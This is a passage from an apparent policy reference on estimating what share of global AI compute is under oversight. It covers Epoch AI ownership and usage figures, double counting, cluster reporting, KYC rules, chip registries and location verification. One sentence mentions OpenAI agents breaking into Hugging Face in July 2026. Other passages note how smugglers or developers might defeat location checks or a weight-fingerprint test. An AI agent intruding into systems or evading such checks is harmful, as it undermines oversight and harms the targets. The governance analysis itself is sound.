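Many chips don't fit neatly into any row. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. The report, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, attributed that number to two unnamed people. The US government had allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government didn't want its companies to depend more on American technology. So it had let in only small quantities, including about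 10,000 chips each for several large internet companies.

An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stock would equal about 600,000 H100e. That is more than half of what Epoch AI said Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the chips don't belong in the 2025 table, and they can't train or run AI models while they remain in a warehouse.

How a 2026 count should treat these chips depends on facts that Reuters didn't report. If Nvidia has delivered them to a buyer, the world total already includes them, and the buyer should be listed as the owner. If Nvidia still owns them, they are unsold inventory and shouldn't be in the total yet. Morrison Foerster points out that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips are already in China, even though they haven't reached the mainland customers who want to use them.

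Estimates can also count the same chips more than once. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that a U.S. House committee released records showing that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That number may include the chips that have already reached Chinese internet companies and many of those in Hong Kong. An approval is only permission to sell, so a count of compute should ignore it until the chip is delivered.

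According to the same Reuters report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards are less powerful than an H200 and comply with export controls. Epoch AI's totals may leave out graphics cards like these even if companies install them in data centres and use them for AI, and orders this large would be a significant omission.

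### Military and intelligence compute

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have even more reason than smugglers' customers to hide what they own. Corvino writes that military AI in China leaves "essentially no public trace". He estimates that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together account for 45,000 H100e of continuous work, and he trusts this number least. He scales up from running chips to the total stock, so each additional H100e of continuous work adds about nine H100e to his total for China. If the true figure were 90,000, that total would rise by about 400,000 H100e.

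Epoch AI's ownership figures have no separate entry for any country's armed forces or intelligence agencies, including those of the United States. Its estimates of who uses compute cover five commercial developers. To fill the gap, researchers would need to know how many chips an agency owns, how many it rents and from whom, and how much contractors use on its behalf. Even a single total for each government would help, and it wouldn't have to reveal where the chips are or what they are used for.

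The sales figures suggest a ceiling on how much compute agencies outside China own. If the agencies bought their chips from the usual vendors, those chips are probably in Epoch's "Other" group, which held about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 2.7 million without the smuggled chips. Neoclouds probably own most of it, so the agencies' share of the world's compute must be well below 14%, unless they have chips from a source that nobody counts. The sales figures suggest no ceiling on what the agencies rent, because if an intelligence agency uses 50,000 of Amazon's chips, they appear in the public figures as Amazon's.

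## Calculating the share of compute under oversight

The governed share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that organisations under a stated level of oversight hold:

governed share = compute held by organisations at or above the stated level ÷ all AI compute on the same date

The share of compute under oversight is quite different depending on whether "held" means owned or used. No government or research group seems to have published such a share, so the calculations here are this reference's own. They are based mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the latest date with figures for both owners and users.

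The oversight rules are newer than those chip estimates, which are for 31 December 2025. California's SB 53 took effect the next day, and the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The results therefore show how much of the end-2025 stock the rules of December 2026 would cover, which isn't quite the share the formula defines.

### Counting by use

The simplest starting point is the five developers whose usage Epoch AI has estimated: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are very likely large frontier developers under California law, which puts their compute at level 2 or above (a legal duty to publish or report). Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 add up as follows:

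1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615 = about 6.1 million H100e

That is 31% of the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running, and the share of running compute was 38%. If it took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the share was 51%.

The 38% figure is the best of the three. The developers' totals include only chips that are ready to use, so dividing them by 20 million compares usable chips with a total that also includes chips not yet installed.

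A less obvious flaw in the 51% figure is that it assumes a two-quarter delay for the world as a whole but a delay of about one quarter for DeepMind and Meta. In Epoch AI's model, a two-quarter delay would mean that only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running. Applying those percentages lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million. The total would probably fall a little further, because a longer delay also means that OpenAI had fewer of the newest chips, which do more work per watt. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's running compute.

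Using one delay for the whole industry is also a simplification. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 of its 852,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, or 92%, compared with 80% for the world if the average delay was one quarter. Uneven delays also make it harder to estimate how much compute is running. If a third of all chips went straight into service and the rest waited a year, assuming a year's delay for every chip would leave out the third of the past year's chips that were already running.

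Adding the medians probably understates the total by only 1% or 2%. Most of the five ranges extend further above the median than below it, and the median of a sum of such estimates is usually slightly higher than the sum of their medians.

Adding the ends of the ranges is a bigger mistake, because it treats all five estimates as likely to be far too low, or far too high, at the same time. It gives a range of 4.3 million to 8.8 million H100e. If the errors were independent, the 90% range for the total would be roughly 5.2 million to 7.4 million, or 33% to 46% of 16 million. But the DeepMind and Meta estimates both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold, so the errors aren't fully independent and the real range is probably somewhat wider.

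The sum also leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the five probably had more compute than any other developer in 2025 and 2026. If that's right, no missing developer had much more than 0.6 million H100e, and each would add at most about four percentage points.

### Counting by ownership

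Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure doesn't measure the share under oversight, even though the owners are well-known American companies that a regulator could easily contact. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws put duties on companies that develop models or bring them to market, and a company doesn't take on those duties by buying chips and renting them out.

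Oracle is the clearest case. It owned just over 1 million H100e, and Epoch AI reports that it mainly rents them out. Those chips may well be under oversight, but only because of who rents them.

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) owned chips and also trained leading models. Together they had about 7.9 million H100e, or 39% of the chips sold. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had another 35%. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI believes those labs use much less compute than Google's and Meta's. Epoch can't say whether the hyperscalers use most of their chips for cloud customers, for their own labs or for AI features in their products.

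It is a coincidence that the 39% from the count by ownership is close to the 38% from the count by use. The ownership count includes chips used to pick advertisements and chips that Google rents to other companies. It leaves out nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they own very little of it.

Location is also a poor substitute for measuring oversight directly. According to Epoch AI's count from customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. But the country has no binding federal law on AI development, and its state laws do not cover most users of those chips. A Texas start-up that trains small models in a US data centre is at level 0.

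### Counting by level of oversight

Of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, the five developers had 6.1 million. Google and Meta used about 1.6 million more for advertising, search, recommendations and other internal work, which laws on general-purpose models probably don't cover. The remaining 8.3 million or so had other uses.

Other users had the remaining 8.3 million, or 52%. They include smaller AI companies, cloud customers, Chinese companies, universities and government agencies, and nobody has worked out which duties apply to them. The low bound in the table counts none of this compute as under oversight, and the high bound counts all of it.

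| Oversight required | What the low bound includes | Low bound | High bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or above (voluntary commitment) | The five developers, which all signed the White House accord | 38% | 90% |
| Level 2 or above (duty to publish or report) | The same five, under California law | 38% | 90% |
| Level 3 or 4 (outside inspection, or power to stop), counting all the compute of a developer with a model on the EU market | The same five, if all of them have such a model | 38% | 90% |
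| Level 3 or 4, counting only chips that run services an authority can stop | Almost nothing that public figures can identify | near 0% | 81% |

The first two rows match because all five developers have legal duties as well as voluntary ones. The last two rows are based on the same law but cover different chips. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU, and in the third row that power counts as oversight of everything the developer does. This is generous, since such an order wouldn't stop the developer's work elsewhere.

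The fourth row counts only the chips that run the services in question, but no developer publishes how much of its compute serves Europeans. The row's high bound excludes compute known to go to research and training, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025 and, judging by its spending, more than half of Anthropic's.

The third row's low bound would be zero without the EU's powers, because American law puts no developer at level 3 until Illinois's audits begin in January 2028.

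At level 2, the true figure is probably in the lower half of the range. A university or a small company that runs somebody else's model is unlikely to have any duty, and the high bound counts all of them as governed.

The largest addition to the low bound would probably come from China. ChinaTalk estimates about 2.8 million H100e for Chinese companies, or 14% of the chips sold. If all of that compute ran public services, which Chinese officials can inspect and suspend, the low bound would rise to about 52%. The real increase must be smaller, because China's rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

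The percentages in the table also depend on how much of a company each duty covers. Counting Google's and Meta's other 1.6 million H100e as governed would raise the low bound from 38% to 48%. An analyst could accidentally make that change by entering "Google" in a spreadsheet instead of "Google DeepMind".

### Counting the same chip twice

A count by owner assigns the chips Anthropic rents from Google to Google, while a count by user assigns them to Anthropic. Both counts are correct, but adding them together counts the rented chips twice. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e and the five developers' 6.1 million add up to 20.3 million, which is more than vendors had ever sold.

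A single count can also include the same chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this by subtracting the chips a parent company rents out before estimating what the company's own lab uses. Epoch AI had nothing to subtract for SpaceX at the end of 2025, because the company didn't start renting out its chips until 2026. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites. Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of them, which left SpaceXAI with 1.1 million at most. Google was due to start renting 110,000 chips in October, probably another 280,000 H100e. Crediting SpaceXAI with the whole fleet while also adding the rented chips to Anthropic's and Google's totals would count about 560,000 H100e twice.

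More than two companies may count the same chip as part of their capacity. For example, Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so CoreWeave could own a chip that Microsoft rents and an AI developer uses. To avoid counting that chip three times, anyone calculating a total has to assign each chip one owner and one user on a given date, then add up the chips by owner or by user, but not both.

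### Why the share can rise without new oversight

The governed share changes when governments pass laws, but it also changes when chips move from companies without duties to companies that have them. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of how quickly that could happen. Suppose two developers use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their compute then grows 33% faster than the total:

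share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share reaches about 41% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If these two developers were the only ones under oversight, then even with no new laws or inspectors, the governed share would double in two and a half years.

Compute outside oversight would grow more than elevenfold in the same period, even as the governed share doubled. Starting from a world total of 100 units, the two developers would go from 20 units to 640, and everybody else from 80 to about 919. A government worried about what people could do with ungoverned chips would have far more to worry about, despite the higher governed share.

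Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. Epoch AI's medians for the five developers at the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e, so their combined compute grew roughly fourfold in a year, while the world's stock tripled. As a share of chips sold, their compute rose from about 22% to 31%.

The rise is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The 2024 estimate for DeepMind runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e, and Epoch AI describes its assumption about DeepMind's share of Google's compute that year as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

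The trend probably continued in 2026, at least for the two largest independent developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and in May Epoch AI thought another year of roughly fourfold growth was likely for both. The world's stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If both rates hold throughout 2026, the two developers will end the year with about 28%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, also predicted that usage would concentrate in the leading developers.

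These developers' share of compute can't keep rising for very long, because a share can't exceed 100%. Well before reaching that limit, they would find it hard to grow faster than the industry that makes their chips. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI data centres and equipment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output.

Decisions inside a company can also change the share. If Google transferred 200,000 H100e from advertising to Gemini, the governed share by use would rise by more than one percentage point. New laws can raise the share suddenly even if no company reassigns any chips. When Illinois's audits begin, a large amount of compute could immediately reach level 3 under American law.

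Anyone comparing two years should calculate the later year's share under both the new rules and the old ones. Comparing the figure under the old rules with the earlier year's share shows how much of the change came from the movement of chips alone.

### How to publish the figure

A published governed share needs at least five things beside the percentage. For the end of 2025 they could look like this:

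| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Running AI chips, assigned to the developer that uses them for research, training or inference |
| Date | Chips on 31 December 2025, rules on 1 December 2026 |
| Level of oversight | Level 2 or above |
| Range | 38% to 90% |
| Unknown remainder | 8.3 million of 16 million H100e, or 52% |

Organisations with a legal duty to publish or report on their AI development used between 38% and 90% of the world's running AI compute. The range is wide because nobody knows which duties apply to the users of 52% of this compute. Giving only the lower figure could lead readers to conclude that the other 62% is unsupervised, which no one has shown.

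Any figure for the share should give the edition of the data as well as the date, because Epoch AI revises its estimates after publication, as it did for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The change in the hyperscalers' share from Epoch AI's original two-thirds to 71% probably reflects a correction rather than new purchases.

Publications also differ on the world total. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put it at 17.1 million H100e by early 2026. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e is 36% of that total, between the shares calculated from chips sold and from chips running.

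The share under oversight also depends on the unit of compute. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak computing speed but about 73% of its capacity for agentic inference, according to a Russian report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If organisations under oversight used half of all Blackwells and 26% of all other chips, their share would be 38% in H100e but about 44% in agentic inference capacity. However, when Epoch AI checked the inference index with a real model, a recent Blackwell system handled only about half the work that the index predicted. Until there is a reason to prefer another unit, H100e is the sensible choice because the ownership and usage estimates are already in H100e.

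It would also help to publish the amount of compute outside oversight in H100e, alongside the percentage. In the example of the two fast-growing developers, the amount rather than the percentage would show the elevenfold increase.

### Whether a single number does more harm than good

There is a reasonable case for not publishing a governed share, because the number counts all oversight at the same level as equally good. A developer that writes and follows a weak safety framework adds as much to the share as one that writes and follows a strict framework. The chips running the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have counted as governed throughout the attack. A minister could truthfully announce that the share had risen even if supervision had become worse.

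The share under oversight also tends to be higher when compute is more concentrated. Suppose a government paid for 500,000 H100e of new compute. Giving the chips to universities would reduce the low bound from 38% to 37%, while giving them to OpenAI would raise it to 40%. But the government may want to spread compute among universities, and there are good reasons not to monitor small users. Heim and colleagues warn that governing compute could create new risks for society. To reach 100%, a government would have to supervise every university cluster, including harmless ones.

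Both objections are convincing reasons not to make the governed share a target, but weaker reasons not to calculate it. Publishing the share separately for each level shows whether a rise consists of voluntary promises or enforceable duties. It can't show how well regulators do their work, so evidence of that has to come from inspections, incident reports and court cases. The concentration problem is easier to deal with. If the publisher adds that the low bound consists of just five companies, readers can see that a higher share may mean more power for those five.

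Leaving the figure out also wouldn't stop people from using similar numbers. They could cite Epoch AI's data for the same date to argue either that a few accountable companies already control AI (the hyperscalers' 71%) or that most of it is out of control (the five developers' 31%). Neither percentage measures how much compute is under oversight.

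## Records and checks that would make the figure reliable

The range for the governed share at the end of 2025 is so wide mainly because outsiders don't know who was using half of the world's running AI compute. A better count of chips wouldn't narrow it much. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who has access to it and what it is doing. In December 2026, Congress was focused mostly on where chips are, although the governed share depends more on who uses them.

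### Reports on large clusters

A government could require anyone with a large cluster to report it. President Biden's 2023 order did this for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the cluster's network also had to be faster than 100 gigabits per second, which left out loosely connected machines. The owner had to tell the Commerce Department where the cluster was and how much computing power it had.

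Such reports would help identify the owners in Epoch AI's "Other" group. But the reporting threshold was high, at about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and it applied to each site separately. A neocloud with 300,000 H100s spread equally over ten sites wouldn't have had to report any of them. The rule also required reports from whoever possessed the cluster, so a report on a rented site wouldn't necessarily have named the developer using it.

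No federal duty to report clusters seems to have replaced the one in the order President Trump revoked. Senator Warner's data-centre bill would apply to much smaller sites, but its reports wouldn't cover chips or customers. Since 2024, EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use, but not how many AI chips they have. Malaysia may get closer to a useful record. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

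A report has to name a site's users to improve the estimate of the governed share. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e. A large frontier developer rents 70,000, small companies with no duties rent 10,000, and another cloud company rents 20,000. A regulator could put the developer's chips at level 2 and the small companies' at level 0, then ask the other cloud company about its customers. If the report named only the site's owner, all 100,000 would stay in the unknown remainder.

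Companies would object that their customer lists and expansion plans are trade secrets. The government could keep the site reports confidential and publish only the total at each level of oversight. That would protect small companies better than very large ones. If one developer rented 280,000 H100e in one quarter, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, its competitors could probably spot the jump in the total. Annual, rounded totals would hide more and still be accurate enough for this purpose.

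Somebody would also have to check the reports. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK systems have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a cloud company establishes who is renting its chips and who owns that customer. Because the company keeps the record, these checks could narrow the largest unknown without a new government database.

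Biden's order would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the rule to also cover domestic customers who use compute on the same scale. That addition matters more for the governed share than the original rule, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

Since November 2026, the main American KYC rule has been an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will give a Chinese company "a significant volume of computing power". (The Bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.) "Significant"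 means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

The 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia is about 120 times that size.

The exporter has to find out whether the data centre knows its customers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep records of those checks, including whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. If the data centre refuses, Katten explains, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above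 the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought its chips years earlier.

These checks could narrow the very wide estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. They won't produce a total by themselves, because exporters and data centres will keep most of the records in their own files. The government may learn most about compute that the rule exempts. A supplier doesn't need a licence if the chips only run a commercial recommender system, such as one that picks videos, but it must first send the Bureau the customer's name and the amount of compute.

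A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies and stay below the threshold at all of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, meaning sites that share work as one system, but these ten wouldn't be linked. The arrangement would work well for serving customers, though poorly for training one large model. Chips that never leave the United States are probably outside the rule too, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. The rule also doesn't cover French or American customers, who could be under any level of oversight.

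The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. Provisions on overseas data centres in another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, might settle the question if Congress passes them.

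KYC checks raise a privacy problem, because a government could learn who is doing large-scale computing and roughly what kind. Heim and colleagues answer that banks and airlines already verify identities, and that cloud companies can estimate a job's type and size from billing and basic hardware data without reading customers' code. The size threshold protects privacy better, because 758 H100s cost about $26 million at the launch price, and a check that starts there will rarely involve a private individual.

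### Export licences

A licence application gives the Bureau the chips' seller, buyer, destination and quantity. These details help identify who owns chips outside the United States, where the "Other" group is hardest to break down.

In March 2026 it looked as if the Bureau might collect this information for almost every country. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. The draft seems to have gone no further in that form. The November rule instead added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes for diversion. It also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration that the government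 never enforced.

American companies don't need a licence for their own sites in those five countries, but the exporter must report each transaction to the Bureau by the start of the following month. These monthly reports may be as useful as the licences for counting compute, because they record actual transactions rather than just permission to make them.

Even the March draft would have left out most of the world's AI compute, because sales within the United States need no export licence, and neither do the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

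Licences also provide little information about what happens after delivery. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. That is a fair criticism of licences as a barrier, but it is less damaging to licences as a record, because even a register that catches 90% of resales would be a big improvement on press reports.

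The stronger objection concerns Washington's power over other countries. Bloomberg Government reported that the March draft would have given Washington broad control over whether and under what conditions other countries could build AI facilities. Accounting doesn't require that control. CNAS (2025) proposed that the Bureau use its existing authority to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported or re-exported, or changes owner. The notification would give the Bureau nearly all the information in a licence application without giving it a veto.

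### One chip's life in a registry

A chip registry would keep an entry for every AI chip above a certain performance level, much as governments do for cars. No government had a general chip registry in December 2026. The table shows how such a registry would track a hypothetical Nvidia chip.

| What happens | What the registry records | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip passes its final test in Taiwan | Serial number, type and date | Nvidia |
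| A server maker in Mexico buys it | New owner and location | Nvidia and the server maker |
| A neocloud in Malaysia buys the finished server | New owner and location | The server maker and the neocloud |
| A developer rents the server | No new owner, but a new user | The neocloud |
| The neocloud sells the server four years later | New owner and location | The neocloud and the buyer |
| The chip fails and a recycler destroys it | End of the entry | The last owner and the recycler |

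Two parties report nearly every step in a chip's life, so one false report would usually produce a mismatch. If a neocloud records a sale and no buyer reports the purchase, the regulator knows which chip is missing and who had it last. The scheme is weakest when a chip is retired, because an owner who wants to sell it illegally can declare it destroyed and a dishonest recycler can agree. The registry would therefore need evidence of destruction, perhaps by having recyclers return part of each chip.

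An inspector wouldn't have to look at every chip. If 1% of the chips an owner declares are missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* serial numbers includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of an owner's declared chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the owner declared 30,000 chips or 300,000. The inspector must choose the sample, and the owner must not have time to move chips between sites. This method can detect missing chips only if they were declared in the first place.

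A registry would improve today's estimates by replacing the "Other" group with names, removing retired chips from the world total and showing whether Nvidia or a customer owns the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It would identify users only if the law required owners to report large rentals. It would also be incomplete at first, because owners would still have to register the chips they already have.

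The lack of a registry also makes other evidence harder to use. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through unprotected monitoring software at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). They included 32 B300s, which need a US licence for export to China. The software exposed each chip's unique identifier, so with a registry, officials could have looked up who bought the B300s. As it was, nobody could say how the chips got there, or even whether they were in China, since internet addresses can give the wrong location.

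That case also shows a security risk. The monitoring software had a serious flaw that let an outsider crash it, and owners had left it publicly accessible. A registry would be a more valuable target because it would hold the location of every large AI cluster in a country. The regulator could reduce the damage from a leak by storing owners' names in a separate system from their exact addresses.

### Checking where a chip is

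Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. So

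maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a server there in 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. This rules out mainland China, though the chip could be in Malaysia. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres.

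A slow answer reveals much less about where a chip is. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds could come from up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, but a chip in Singapore on a congested network could be just as slow. A smuggler can add delay but not remove it, so a chip in China can't appear closer to Singapore than it is. The smuggler's best hope is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server, which would then answer for the chip.

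IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and that the software update needed for the method might cost less than a million dollars.

CSET's 2026 study compared the timed message with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and the timed message met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. Feldgoise says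 the timed message has serious limitations, and he still sees inspections as a useful supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result.

Location tracking doesn't identify who is using a chip, which is its biggest limitation for counting governed compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right about this, though its claim that tracking isn't feasible at scale is hard to believe given CSET's findings. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 8% of all those sold by the end of 2025. Even perfect location records could therefore correct the governed share by only a few percentage points.

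The Chip Security Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, would make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says his version would require security mechanisms in advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't require tracking technology and let companies rely on some of their existing practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a congressional press release, says it mandated location verification. The accounts may differ because the bill left much of the detail to the Commerce Department.

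By November the Act was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Unnamed sources told Eastland that congressional leaders had agreed in early December to put it in the final defence package (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The text would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.

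The word "or" matters because CSET found that inventory tools weren't secure enough. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia later announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits. If the software depends on the customer to run it honestly, it has the weakness that CSET identified. The requirement also doesn't cover neoclouds inside the United States or other companies' chips.

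Built-in tracking makes some buyers suspicious. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any, and its slogan against the Chip Security Act is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch. That answers the objection about what the law requires, but it may not persuade a foreign government, which has to trust both Nvidia and every later Congress.

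Customers who don't trust a monitored chip will look for an unmonitored one. For now they have few alternatives, because Huawei produces much less than Nvidia. But each customer who switches permanently removes some compute from the American record. A government that wants good statistics therefore has a reason to demand only the tracking it needs.

### Finding facilities that nobody has declared

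All these records depend on somebody filing them. To find a facility whose owner files nothing, investigators could start with the factories and subtract:

missing chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − unsold chips − destroyed chips

If factories made 1,000,000 chips, owners declared 930,000, vendors still held 40,000 and recyclers had destroyed 10,000, then 20,000 would be missing, enough for a large training cluster. Nuclear inspectors balance accounts of uranium and plutonium in much the same way.

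The calculation only works if the production figure is very accurate. In this example, a 2% error would be as large as the result. Epoch AI's correction for Oracle alone was larger than its median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. Public estimates therefore can't reveal a hidden facility by subtraction. Chip makers' shipment records might, because a company such as TSMC knows how many chips it has delivered.

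The balance shows that chips are missing but not where they are. Power use may narrow the search. A hidden site with 50,000 H100s would need about 73 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to draw from a public grid unnoticed. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But heat and power use don't distinguish AI from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

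Small sites are much harder to find this way. Training the language model BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than many ordinary industrial buildings use. Ordinary satellite photographs help mainly with large sites, and even Epoch AI's list of large sites, which draws on such photographs, is far from complete.

People who work at a hidden site, or who sold it chips, know things that satellite images can't show. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 to encourage them to come forward. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected in successful cases. The Bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers couldn't punish the informant. The bill still needed the House's approval. It would reward only reports of illegal exports, so an employee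 who reported a lawful but undeclared data centre in Texas could not claim a reward.

American officials have also secretly put trackers in some chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can expose a smuggling route, as can the trade and procurement records that Kondi used. Neither provides a total, because investigators choose shipments they already suspect.

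A finished model may also contain evidence of which chips trained it. Before training starts, software fills the model with pseudorandom numbers in an arrangement that depends on the type of GPU. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue claimed that traces of this pattern survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that he exactly reproduced 445 rows of a DeepSeek model's original numbers on a Blackwell B300, but not on an H100. He found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies. For another 24 models, his results matched the hardware the developers had declared.

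If other researchers confirm the method, regulators could use it to check what developers say about their hardware. It requires published weights, and it wouldn't show how many chips were used or where they were. Location matters because Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia at the time. A developer who knew about the test could presumably defeat it by generating the first set of numbers on a different chip.

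### What works now and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means the remaining work is ordinary engineering. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one is only a concept. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

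| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Misses private data centres and doesn't combine companies |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with honest users, near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised jobs |
| KYC checks | Near-term | Customers can split their work between companies |
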